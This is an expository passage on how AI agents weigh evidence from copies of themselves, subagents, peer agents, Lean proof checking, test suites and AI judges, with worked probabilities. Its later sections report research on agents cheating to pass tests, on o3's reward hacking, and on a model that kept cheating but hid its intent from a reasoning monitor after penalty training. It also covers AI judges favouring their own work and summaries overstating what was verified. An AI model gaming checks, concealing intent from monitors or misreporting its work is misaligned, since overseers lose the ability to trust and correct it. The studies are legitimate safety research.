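When an agent disagrees with a different model, it can consider whether one of them has a better record on such questions, but it can't do this with an identical copy, which has the same record. Suppose the agent in the bus company example assumes that the "trips" column counts a journey with one change of bus as one trip, while a copy with the same context assumes that it counts as two.

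The copies have the same weights and have read the same text, so the agent was exactly as likely to say "one" and the copy "two" as the reverse, whichever answer is true. The fact that "one" came from the agent rather than the copy is therefore no evidence for it. If the column must count the journey one way or the other, each answer now has a probability of 50%, however confident the agent was before.

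Disagreement between copies is a purer case than the disagreements between friends that philosophers discuss. Enoch defends judging a friend from one's own perspective, but his defense has little force when the other party started from the same perspective and could just as easily have said "one".

Shared errors reduce the value of a copy's agreement but not of its disagreement. Suppose that on 60% of yes-or-no questions every copy gives the right answer, and on the other 40% each copy is in effect tossing a coin. Each copy is then right 80% of the time. The table compares what the agent should believe after hearing from a copy and after hearing from an independent source that is also right 80% of the time.

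| | The other source agrees | The other source disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 87.5% | 50% |
| Independent source | 94% | 50% |

The copy's disagreement counts against the answer as much as the independent source's does, with a weight of −1.39, but its agreement has a weight of only 0.56, compared with 1.39 for the independent source. On questions with more than two possible answers, disagreement can count even more heavily against the answer, because both copies may be wrong.

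When copies disagree, their confidence may not show which one is right. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred the option it chose at the moment it wrote its answer. In samples that disagreed with the majority, the model typically favored its answer over the next best option by odds of at least 780 million to one. When samples for the same question disagreed, the right ones were no more likely than the wrong ones to show such a strong preference. This is only one small model, but the result is a reason not to settle a dispute between copies by asking which is more certain.

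When the agent and a copy disagree, their written solutions can show which answer to prefer. If one solution added 7 and 8 to get 16, the agent should prefer the other, even if the faulty solution is its own. If it finds no such reason to prefer one answer, it has learned that its own is unstable, because the same model can reach either answer from the same information. In the bus example, this happens because the context doesn't include how the database counts a change of bus. A third copy would have to guess too, so the agent should look for the database's documentation or ask the company.

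## Relying on copies that hold different information

Two copies with the same context can only guess whether a journey with a change of bus counts as one trip or two, but a copy that has read the database's documentation can settle the question. Agents often start copies because there is more to read than one context can hold, so each copy reads a part and reports back. What a copy read may be new to the agent, but the agent would mostly have formed the same opinion of it.

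### From a long investigation to a short report

Suppose the bus company asks why trips rose by 15%. The agent in charge, or lead agent, might proceed like this:

1. It divides the question into parts, such as fares, new routes and how the database counts trips.
2. It writes instructions for a copy on each part. By default, the copy sees little else, so it doesn't know what the lead agent has already ruled out unless the instructions include it.
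3. Each copy runs its own loop. The copy working on fares might make 40 searches, open 25 pages and reject most of them.
4. That copy writes a final response of perhaps 150 words, which the scaffold passes to the lead agent as a tool result.
5. The lead agent combines the responses into an answer, usually without opening any of the 25 pages.

At step 4, the lead agent loses the searches that found nothing, the evidence the copy rejected, and the reasons for rejecting it. It may also lose the connections between sources. In *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, a single agent has the same problem because only its notebook carries forward, not its reasoning. The instructions therefore require the agent to record judgments about the quality of evidence, for example that three articles cite the same press release. Without that note, the articles would look like three separate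 confirmations.

A subagent's doubts can also fail to reach the lead agent, which receives only the subagent's final answer. Yang and colleagues found that the Qwen models they studied often noted a conflict in their reasoning but rarely mentioned it in their final answers.

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a copy finds six independent clues about whether a fare cut caused the increase, each pointing the right way 65% of the time. Three support the claim and three count against it, so a reader who started at 50% should stay there. If the copy mentions only the three supporting clues, the reader will end up 86% sure that the fare cut caused the increase.

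The lead agent also depends on the copy's account of its own work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) gives rules for judging whether the records of a long task support a statement about what an agent did. The rules distinguish planned actions from executed ones, attempts from successes, reading a file from modifying it, and claimed verification from actual verification. A summary can blur all of these distinctions. "Checked against the monthly reports" might mean that the copy compared every figure, that it compared one, or that it tried to open the reports and failed. If the lead agent has access to the scaffold's record of the copy's tool calls, it can find out which of these happened, and this is more reliable than asking the copy again.

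### Evidence and judgment in a copy's report

Suppose the copy that read the documentation reports, "Since July 2025, the database has counted a change of bus as a second trip. The 15% increase is therefore overstated." The first sentence is evidence. How much it should change the lead agent's mind depends on how reliable the documentation is and how accurately the copy read it. The second is a judgment the lead agent would probably have reached from the first on its own, because it has the same weights as the copy.

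If *E* is the evidence, *J* is the copy's conclusion from it and *H* is the claim in question, then once the lead agent has *E*,

*P*(*H* | *E* and *J*) ≈ *P*(*H* | *E*).

The copy's agreement adds a little weight, but not much, because copies share many of their mistakes.

A copy's conclusion is much more useful if the lead agent hasn't seen the evidence behind it. The copy then resembles the experts in Hedden's rule of deference, since it reasons as well as the lead agent and has information the lead agent lacks. But the conclusion alone is a poor replacement for the evidence, because the lead agent can't check whether the copy misread something and can't combine the copy's facts with those from other copies.

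The lead agent can't always separate what a copy read from what the copy already believed. Bara (2026) points out in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that a model asked only to paraphrase a document may correct or supplement it with knowledge from training. A sentence that begins "the documentation says" could therefore contain the copy's own guess. The lead agent will have trouble noticing, because the guess will probably seem plausible to it too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a source's errors more often when those errors match answers the models were already inclined to give. A copy is more likely than most sources to make such errors. For an important claim, the lead agent should ask the copy for the exact passage and where to find it.

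### One finding, five reports

Suppose one copy reads in a news article that the city made buses free on Sundays in 2025, and posts this to a shared forum. Four other copies, working on other parts of the question, see the post and repeat it in their reports, so the lead agent has five reports of free Sunday buses, all based on one article.

Suppose the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, such articles are right 75% of the time, and a copy reads an article correctly 90% of the time and otherwise reports the opposite. A single report is then right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. How much five matching reports should change the initial 50% depends on where they came from.

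| How the other four copies got the claim | Confidence the five reports justify | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| They repeated the forum post | 70% | 0.85 |
| Each read the same article | 75% | 1.10 |
| Each read a different, independent article | 98.6% | 4.24 |

If the lead agent counts five confirmations when the copies only repeated a post, it gives the finding five times the weight it should. Having all five copies read the article helps a little, because they are unlikely to all misread it, but their confidence can't exceed the article's 75% reliability. Even the 98.6% is too high for real copies, which tend to misread things in the same way.

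The reports could be word for word the same in all three cases, so no rule based only on what they say can be right every time, as Bara proves. If two reports agree and each is right 70% of the time, the reader should be 70% sure if one copied the other and 84.5% sure if they are independent. Any single confidence level will be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of those two cases.

Bara also measured the effect with a small language model. The model read memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's total revenue from figures for three parts of the business. The memos contained random errors. Software then combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, this fell to 26%, because the range kept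 narrowing around the memo's error. With 16 estimates, the range contained the true revenue 40% of the time when they all came from one memo, but 93% of the time when each came from a different memo, so the number of estimates was not the problem in itself.

Repeated readings of one memo didn't correct even the model's own mistakes very well, because those mistakes had a correlation of 0.72 across readings. When the memo's error is also counted, Bara's figures imply that 32 readings of one memo are worth only about 1.2 independent estimates.

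Bara tried to remedy this by merging similar reports, using software that grouped them by wording. The software detected writing style rather than where the information came from, which was what mattered. Changing how the reports were written changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of original sources changed it by only 0.04.

### Whether models discount repetition

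Some current models can discount reports from a shared source very accurately if the prompt gives them all the relevant numbers. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models with six yes-or-no reports, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly the errors of reports from the same source were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the probabilities that Bayes' theorem requires. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement between reports from the same source.

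| Correlation within a source | Independent reports that three agreeing reports are worth | Weight Haiku 5.5 gave them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

When the correlation was 1, the second and third reports added nothing, but Haiku counted the three as nearly three separate reports.

Telling a model to count each source once, using only its earliest report, improved Haiku's answers when the correlation was 1 but made them worse when it was 0, because reports with independent errors deserve full weight even if they carry the same source label. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, so at zero correlation their answers went from nearly exact to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

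A lead agent rarely knows these correlations, and it may not know that its reports share a source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), AI judges assessed false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented news outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the claim 76% of the time after three identical reports and 100% after three reports in different words. Gemini took account of a note that the reports shared one source, but two smaller models ignored it. Copies that each summarize the same article will naturally use different words, so their reports are the kind that Gemini accepted more often.

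Agents can also share a mistaken inference when all their evidence is true. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes agents that read the same feed and inferred the same unsupported connection between true pieces of information. The group accepted the resulting rumor more than half the time, whether the agents took a majority vote or a judge with access to the original material reviewed their reports. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added.

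Such records would also help investigators diagnose failures. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) gives the example of a system that accepts two reports with a common origin. To decide whether this was a mistake, an investigator needs the log entry, proof that the entry concerns these two reports, the rule for accepting reports, and a statement of whether the log is complete. One of the paper's principles is that a missing record doesn't prove that something didn't happen. Likewise, a subagent's summary that mentions no contrary evidence doesn't establish that the copy found none, or even that it looked.

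### Agents as peers

In the setups described so far, a lead agent calls the copies as tools. Anthropic's experiments on multiagent systems, published in August 2026, also cover the harder case of agents that work as peers, with no clear hierarchy and sometimes with their own goals.

Peers can still work well together if they don't rely on one another's results. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum, peer review of findings and a separate agent to make final decisions. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found more largely because it searched more widely. About half of the flaws it found were outside the core code to which the independent agents were confined. Within the core code, the two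 methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would have found far more than the independent agents did alone. When one agent missed a flaw, it did not cause any other agent to miss one.

Agents do worse when they need one another's information. Anthropic tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, which psychologists use to study human groups. Suppose four agents have to choose between two sites for a bus depot, and all the facts are equally important. All four know three points for the north site and one for the south. Each also knows another point for the south that nobody else knows. Every agent therefore prefers the north site, by three points to two, even though the group as a whole knows five points for the south, which makes it the better choice.

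If the agents report only their preferences, north wins by four votes to none. Adding up their individual tallies also favors north, by 12 points to 8, because it counts each shared fact four times. To get the right answer, they have to exchange the facts themselves and count each one once.

In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed decisions such as hiring or buying property, then voted. The best option won a majority in about 85% of episodes for groups of Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had all of it. Random voting would have given the best option at least three votes 31% of the time. Some of the groups did worse than that because the facts they shared favored a worse option.

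Anthropic compares this to human groups, which tend to discuss what everyone already knows. People don't mention what only they know, or don't press it once a consensus has formed. Copies may be especially prone to this because they have the same sense of what is worth mentioning. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name.

### Liars and lone dissenters

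A group in which everyone accepts unusual claims would do well on hidden profiles but would be easy to deceive. Anthropic also tested whether agents are easy to deceive. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted "scouts". One scout lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so its lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports, but nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable.

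Newer models generally did better. On the route task, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the models with a policy that trusted everyone and another that excluded a scout as soon as two others contradicted it.

These results explain why Anthropic thinks no single level of skepticism will work. A more skeptical agent would resist the lying scout, but it would also dismiss the one colleague who knows something important about the south site. A more trusting agent would have the opposite problem. Every model Anthropic tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but they didn't reliably act on this without prompting.

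The argument is a convincing objection to one fixed setting, but an agent doesn't have to get worse at one task to get better at the other. Mythos 5 did well on both. An agent can often distinguish the two situations by considering what the other sources could have known. Scouts who observed the same route contradict the lying scout's report, which is evidence against it. The other three never looked at what the colleague reported about the south site, so their silence is no evidence against it.

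This test fails if a liar invents something that no one else could have seen. The agent then needs to check the claim directly or know the source's track record. Anthropic notes that human societies handle such cases through reputations and through courts, which discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome while protecting a lone witness. Agents usually don't know each other and have no reputation to lose.

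### Herding

Even honest agents with independent evidence can mislead one another if they report in sequence and pass on only their conclusions. In the model in *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026), the first agent reports what its own evidence suggests. The second does the same, even if its evidence conflicts with the first report. If the first two reports match, a third agent with contrary evidence should rationally ignore that evidence, because the two reports outweigh it. The third report therefore adds no new information, so the fourth agent and every later one are in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade.

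Suppose each agent's own evidence is right 70% of the time. The first two agents are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, their reports cancel out, and the process starts again with the next two. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%, however many agents take part. The cascade is only as reliable as two independent reports that agree, because its conclusion contains no further evidence. A majority vote of 25 such agents, each using only its own evidence, would be wrong about 2% of the time.

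This model assumes that everyone reasons perfectly. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do by adapting Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents could also see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. For each of 13 language models, the researchers ran 16 groups of 720 agents that saw these counts, eight with the titles in random order and eight with the most recommended songs first. They also ran one group of 1,440 agents that saw no counts.

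Seeing the counts changed what every model recommended. On average, the models' choices diverged from independent choices about nine times as much as humans' did when the song titles were in random order, and four times as much when they were in order of popularity, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For all 13 models, when the most popular songs were listed first, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent group did.

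Human groups partly corrected themselves. In 15 of the 16 original Music Lab groups with visible counts, the ranking moved closer to people's independent preferences in the second half of the experiment. The models' rankings did not move consistently in either direction when popular songs were listed first.

More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level, so newer models may herd even less. The comparison with people is also rough, because they listened to real songs while the models read lyrics. The choice of which song to recommend has no right answer, and an agent that can read only four of 48 songs might reasonably start with those that others liked. The experiment is therefore better evidence that small early differences grow in groups of agents than that herding makes their answers less accurate.

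Other research suggests that adding agents won't solve the problem. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, model agents that attend to only part of what others write. When attention is narrow, the group has only as much information as a limited number of independent opinions would provide, however large the group becomes. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that agents' opinions in a group are driven by a tendency to follow the majority and by the model's own bias toward certain positions. Copies have the same bias, so an early majority among them is likely to favor positions the rest already lean toward.

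Discussion can also make factual answers worse. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of a small open model debate hard questions for three rounds. The debate tended to amplify errors, and the teams often did worse than a single model. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to copies giving in to one another and agreeing too early.

Those copies had all read the same question, so they had little to exchange except opinions, and it makes sense to keep such copies apart until each has answered. But no agent choosing the depot has enough facts to decide alone, so keeping those agents apart would guarantee the wrong choice. They should list what they know and where they learned it before any of them states a preference.

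## Proof checkers, tests and AI judges

Copies that pool everything they know can still agree on a wrong answer. A verifier provides a different kind of evidence because it accepts or rejects a finished result regardless of how the agent reached it. As with a tool's report, the weight of an acceptance depends on how much more likely the verifier is to accept a right result than a wrong one.

A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, while a test suite lets some wrong programs through. An AI judge may also miss the mistakes the agent is likely to make.

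### What Lean's kernel checks

To have Lean check a theorem, an agent supplies a formal statement and a proof. The proof is usually a script of commands called tactics, which automate reasoning steps such as simplifying an equation. Lean expands the script into a complete proof in its core logic, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody needs to trust the tactics, because their output still has to pass the kernel. Nobody needs to trust the script's author either, since the kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from a careless copy of the agent or a famous mathematician.

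*Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) says that a human auditor doesn't need to read the proof if the theorems are stated as intended and the code compiles using only Lean's standard axioms.

Stating a theorem correctly in Lean can be hard. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives the example of a formula stating that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip is harmless because nobody can prove the false formula. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. If the author accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. The Lean community's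 *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can also redefine the natural numbers, so that a statement reads like Fermat's theorem but means something else.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. In 2026 the company Axiom formalized a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and according to Xena, nobody was known to claim to have checked them all carefully. The post presents the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. This is partly convincing, since a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the classification false and therefore unprovable. But the proof wouldn't reveal a definition that let in too many groups, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

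Lean code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the Lean check doesn't cover the conjecture. OpenAI never said otherwise, and its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the release as including formalizations of "many of the proofs".

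Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles, even if the theorem stays the same. They found that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written one. This doesn't matter to an agent that needs only the theorem, but an agent that wants to use a step from the written proof should first find out whether Lean checked that step. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve, but this concerns the worst case, and mathematicians can usually resolve the ambiguities they meet.

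### Axioms and bugs

A Lean proof can be trusted only as far as its axioms. Writing "sorry" in place of a missing step makes Lean treat the gap as an axiom. According to Lean's reference manual, a single command lists every axiom behind a theorem, and a complete proof should normally show only three standard ones. Any other axiom should be examined, because Lean can't check whether new axioms are consistent, and an inconsistent one would let an agent prove anything.

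A proof can rely on extra assumptions without being deceptive. *An independent proof of the even-dimensional S-matrix inequality* (2026) discloses that its Lean proof depends on an unformalized lemma from an earlier paper. It also discloses that the proof leaves one calculation to compiled code, so a reader has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. However, authors can put assumptions into the theorem's own hypotheses, and the list of axioms won't show those.

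The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The "disproof" exploited a missing check in the kernel, as Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Another user reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix one hour after he reported it.

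The "disproof" also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that another programmer had written independently. That version had a different bug, which had been fixed in the current one. If each kernel wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million, and their errors were independent, both would accept the same bad proof only once in a trillion. That calculation is reasonable for honest mistakes, but not when a search is looking for anything both kernels will accept, because the search can find a proof that exploits both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

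Lean's manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes the statement in a separate file, and the agent submits a proof. Comparator checks that the agent proved exactly that statement, so the agent can't make its job easier by rewording the theorem. It also checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and can run several kernels on it.

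Lean now comes with four extra kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura notes that the official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Programmers can remove many bugs this way, but they still have to trust some things without proof.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

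The usual way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of *n* that methods can get arbitrarily close to. Volker Strassen reduced the known upper limit on this exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reduced it to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the exponent to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

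Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the formal statement is short enough to read. It defines programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and requires their output to equal the matrix product exactly. It puts the exponent at 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the proof, which runs to about 258,000 lines. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the proof, which used only the three standard axioms.

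OpenAI's paper goes further than the Lean proof in two ways. It allows programs to divide, while the formal version doesn't. This gap is small because Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite fields, removing divisions doesn't change the exponent. The paper also gives a lower bound for each matrix size, *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 131,072 for 256-by-256 matrices. An agent can cite the exponent based on the Lean check, but citing the figure of 131,072 means relying on the written proof.

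The withdrawals among OpenAI's October papers are weak evidence of how much this matters. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day. None of the three had Lean code, but a sign error was behind all three withdrawals, so they are closer to one failure than to three. More than half of the 722 papers had no Lean code, so a single failure would probably have been among them even if formalization made no difference. The better reason to trust the formalized results is that the kernel would have rejected a sign error.

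### Why the kernel can outweigh the agent

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that its proof is correct, and the kernel accepts every correct formal proof but only one flawed proof in a million. An acceptance then has a weight of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, and leaves almost no doubt that the proof is correct. The agent couldn't get this much evidence by rereading the proof, because it would tend to miss the same errors again. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the agent from trusting the kernel, because the agent needs only good evidence that the kernel is reliable, not a proof.

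The remaining doubt is whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. If there is a 2% chance that it doesn't, the agent should be about 98% sure of the theorem. More time spent on the proof would be wasted, so the agent should read the definitions instead. If it later thinks it has found a mistake in the accepted proof, it has most likely misread the proof.

A rejection is far weaker evidence than an acceptance. The kernel may reject a proof because the agent skipped a step or misremembered a lemma's name. The agent then knows that this proof is incomplete but has learned little about whether the theorem is true.

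### What a passed test is worth

A test suite runs a program on selected inputs and checks the results, so it can miss faults that appear only on other inputs. Suppose a suite passes every correct program and 1% of wrong ones. A pass then has a weight of ln(1/0.01), or 4.61. The agent's confidence after a pass should also depend on the base rate, which is how often such attempts are correct.

| Attempts that are correct | Log-odds before the test | Log-odds after a pass | Chance that a passing program is correct |
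|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 5.01 | 99.3% |
| 10% | −2.20 | 2.41 | 91.7% |
| 1% | −4.60 | 0.01 | 50.3% |

In the last row, 10,000 attempts would include 100 correct programs, all of which pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 99 pass. Almost half of the 199 passing programs are therefore wrong.

An agent that overestimates how often it succeeds will therefore trust its tests too much. The model in the conjecture study estimated its chance of success at about 62% but succeeded about 10% of the time. With the test suite above, an equally overconfident agent would be 99% sure that a passing program is correct when it should be 92% sure.

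Retrying has a similar effect. If an agent can't solve a problem, and each wrong attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing the tests, it has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. Its report may mention only the attempt that passed. In practice the attempts won't be independent, because a test suite tends to miss particular kinds of mistakes. An agent that makes such a mistake may pass on the first try.

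The worst case is an agent that writes its own tests. If it misreads the specification, it will probably write a program and a test that both follow the misreading. The program then passes, but this is no evidence that the agent read the specification correctly. Tests that someone else wrote before the agent began are much better evidence.

Real test suites often pass more than 1% of wrong programs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu, 2025) examined AI-written fixes for bugs in real software. Of the fixes that the SWE-bench benchmark counted as correct, 7.8% failed the developers' full set of tests. That is a percentage of the fixes that passed the benchmark, so the share of wrong fixes that passed depends on how many fixes were wrong overall. If half of all the fixes were correct, about 8.5% of the wrong ones would have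 passed, and a pass would have a weight of 2.5 instead of 4.61.

### Agents that aim at the test

The 1% in the example applies to programs whose author was trying to solve the problem. Developers often train agents by rewarding them when their code passes tests, so a wrong program that passes earns the same reward as a correct one. When a correct solution is hard to find, the agent may more easily learn to recognize the test's inputs and return the expected outputs, or to edit the test. A prompt that tells an agent to make the tests pass can encourage the same behavior.

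This can make an old error rate useless. Suppose the share of wrong programs that pass rises from 1% to 30%. If 60% of attempts are correct, the chance that a passing program is right falls from 99% to 83%. If only 1% are correct, it falls from 50% to 3%.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often AI agents cheat to pass tests. It changed the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. An agent that follows the specification can't pass such a test, so every pass is a sign of cheating. In one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks. Hiding the tests from the agents nearly eliminated cheating, and stricter instructions also reduced it.

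METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks partly because the model could see the whole scoring function. o3 is more than a year old, and newer models may cheat at a different rate. Stronger checks can fail too. In 2026, a proof checker accepted the Collatz "disproof", a false result produced with AI assistance.

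Developers can't reliably stop a model from cheating by penalizing what it writes while it reasons. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, penalized a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. An agent that checks a copy's work should therefore run tests that the copy hasn't seen, and shouldn't treat an innocent explanation as evidence that the copy passed without cheating.

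### AI judges

Many results, such as a summary or a business plan, have no proof or test, so developers often ask a language model to judge them, or combine the votes of several. The nine judges in Kohli's study had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were worth only about two independent votes because they made many of the same mistakes.

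On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 questions and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, the expected figure would have been 99.99%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes in a separate test in which it compared pairs of responses.

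The number of effective votes varies with the judges and the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between ten judges' errors, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even those from different companies. When judges compared two AI systems, ignoring these shared errors made one system look significantly better without enough evidence in up to 28% of comparisons.

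An agent can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The contradiction exposes those 6 errors. In the other 4, both judges reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the agent can't distinguish them from correct ones. Training a judge to be consistent can therefore make its remaining errors harder to find.

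Judges may also favor their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models scored their own summaries higher than other models' summaries, although human readers thought both were equally good. Models that were better at recognizing their own writing favored it more.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so self-preference is not always bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases by using questions with checkable answers. Much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were especially likely to prefer them anyway. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this tendency.

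This matters most when an agent asks a copy of itself to approve its work. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers from any source, 20% of wrong answers from other models, and 50% of wrong answers from its own copies. Its approval then has a weight of 1.50 for another model's answer but only 0.59 for a copy's. A single accuracy figure for the judge would hide this difference.

### Correcting one's own answers

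The easiest judge to use is the agent itself, rechecking its answer with no new information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to solve problems, look for mistakes, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which an agent can't do on a real task.

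Simple arithmetic explains why a second look is risky for a model that is usually right. If its accuracy is *a*, and it fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*f* − *as*.

At 95.5% accuracy, correcting every wrong answer would gain 4.5 points, but making just 5% of the right answers wrong would lose 4.8. Asking for a search for mistakes can also suggest that there is one. The "reflection" wording in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect even without a misleading clue.

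Models have since become much better at correcting themselves while they work on a problem. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers teaches them to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. After receiving a lot of feedback in training, they need none while solving a new problem. In Althoubi's 2026 experiments, turning on a model's reasoning mode made wrong answers much less common, although the improvement came from reasoning in general as well as from correcting mistakes.

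The evidence is weaker for reviewing a finished answer. In the 2026 studies, the models Ma and Zhang tested rarely changed an answer chosen by vote when they reasoned again, and Kraishan found that telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result barely helped. These were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may review their own work better.

Models may have difficulty correcting a mistake partly because it appears to be their own. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier text. The 14 models he tested often corrected an error in the user's message but continued from the same error when it appeared to be their own. Adding "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, so the models already had the knowledge to correct it.

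An agent can use this by giving its answer to a fresh copy as somebody else's work. This should help with an error the copy can spot once it looks, such as a dropped minus sign, but it won't help with a false belief that both learned in training, because the copy will find nothing wrong with it.

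## How agent software loses the origin of a statement

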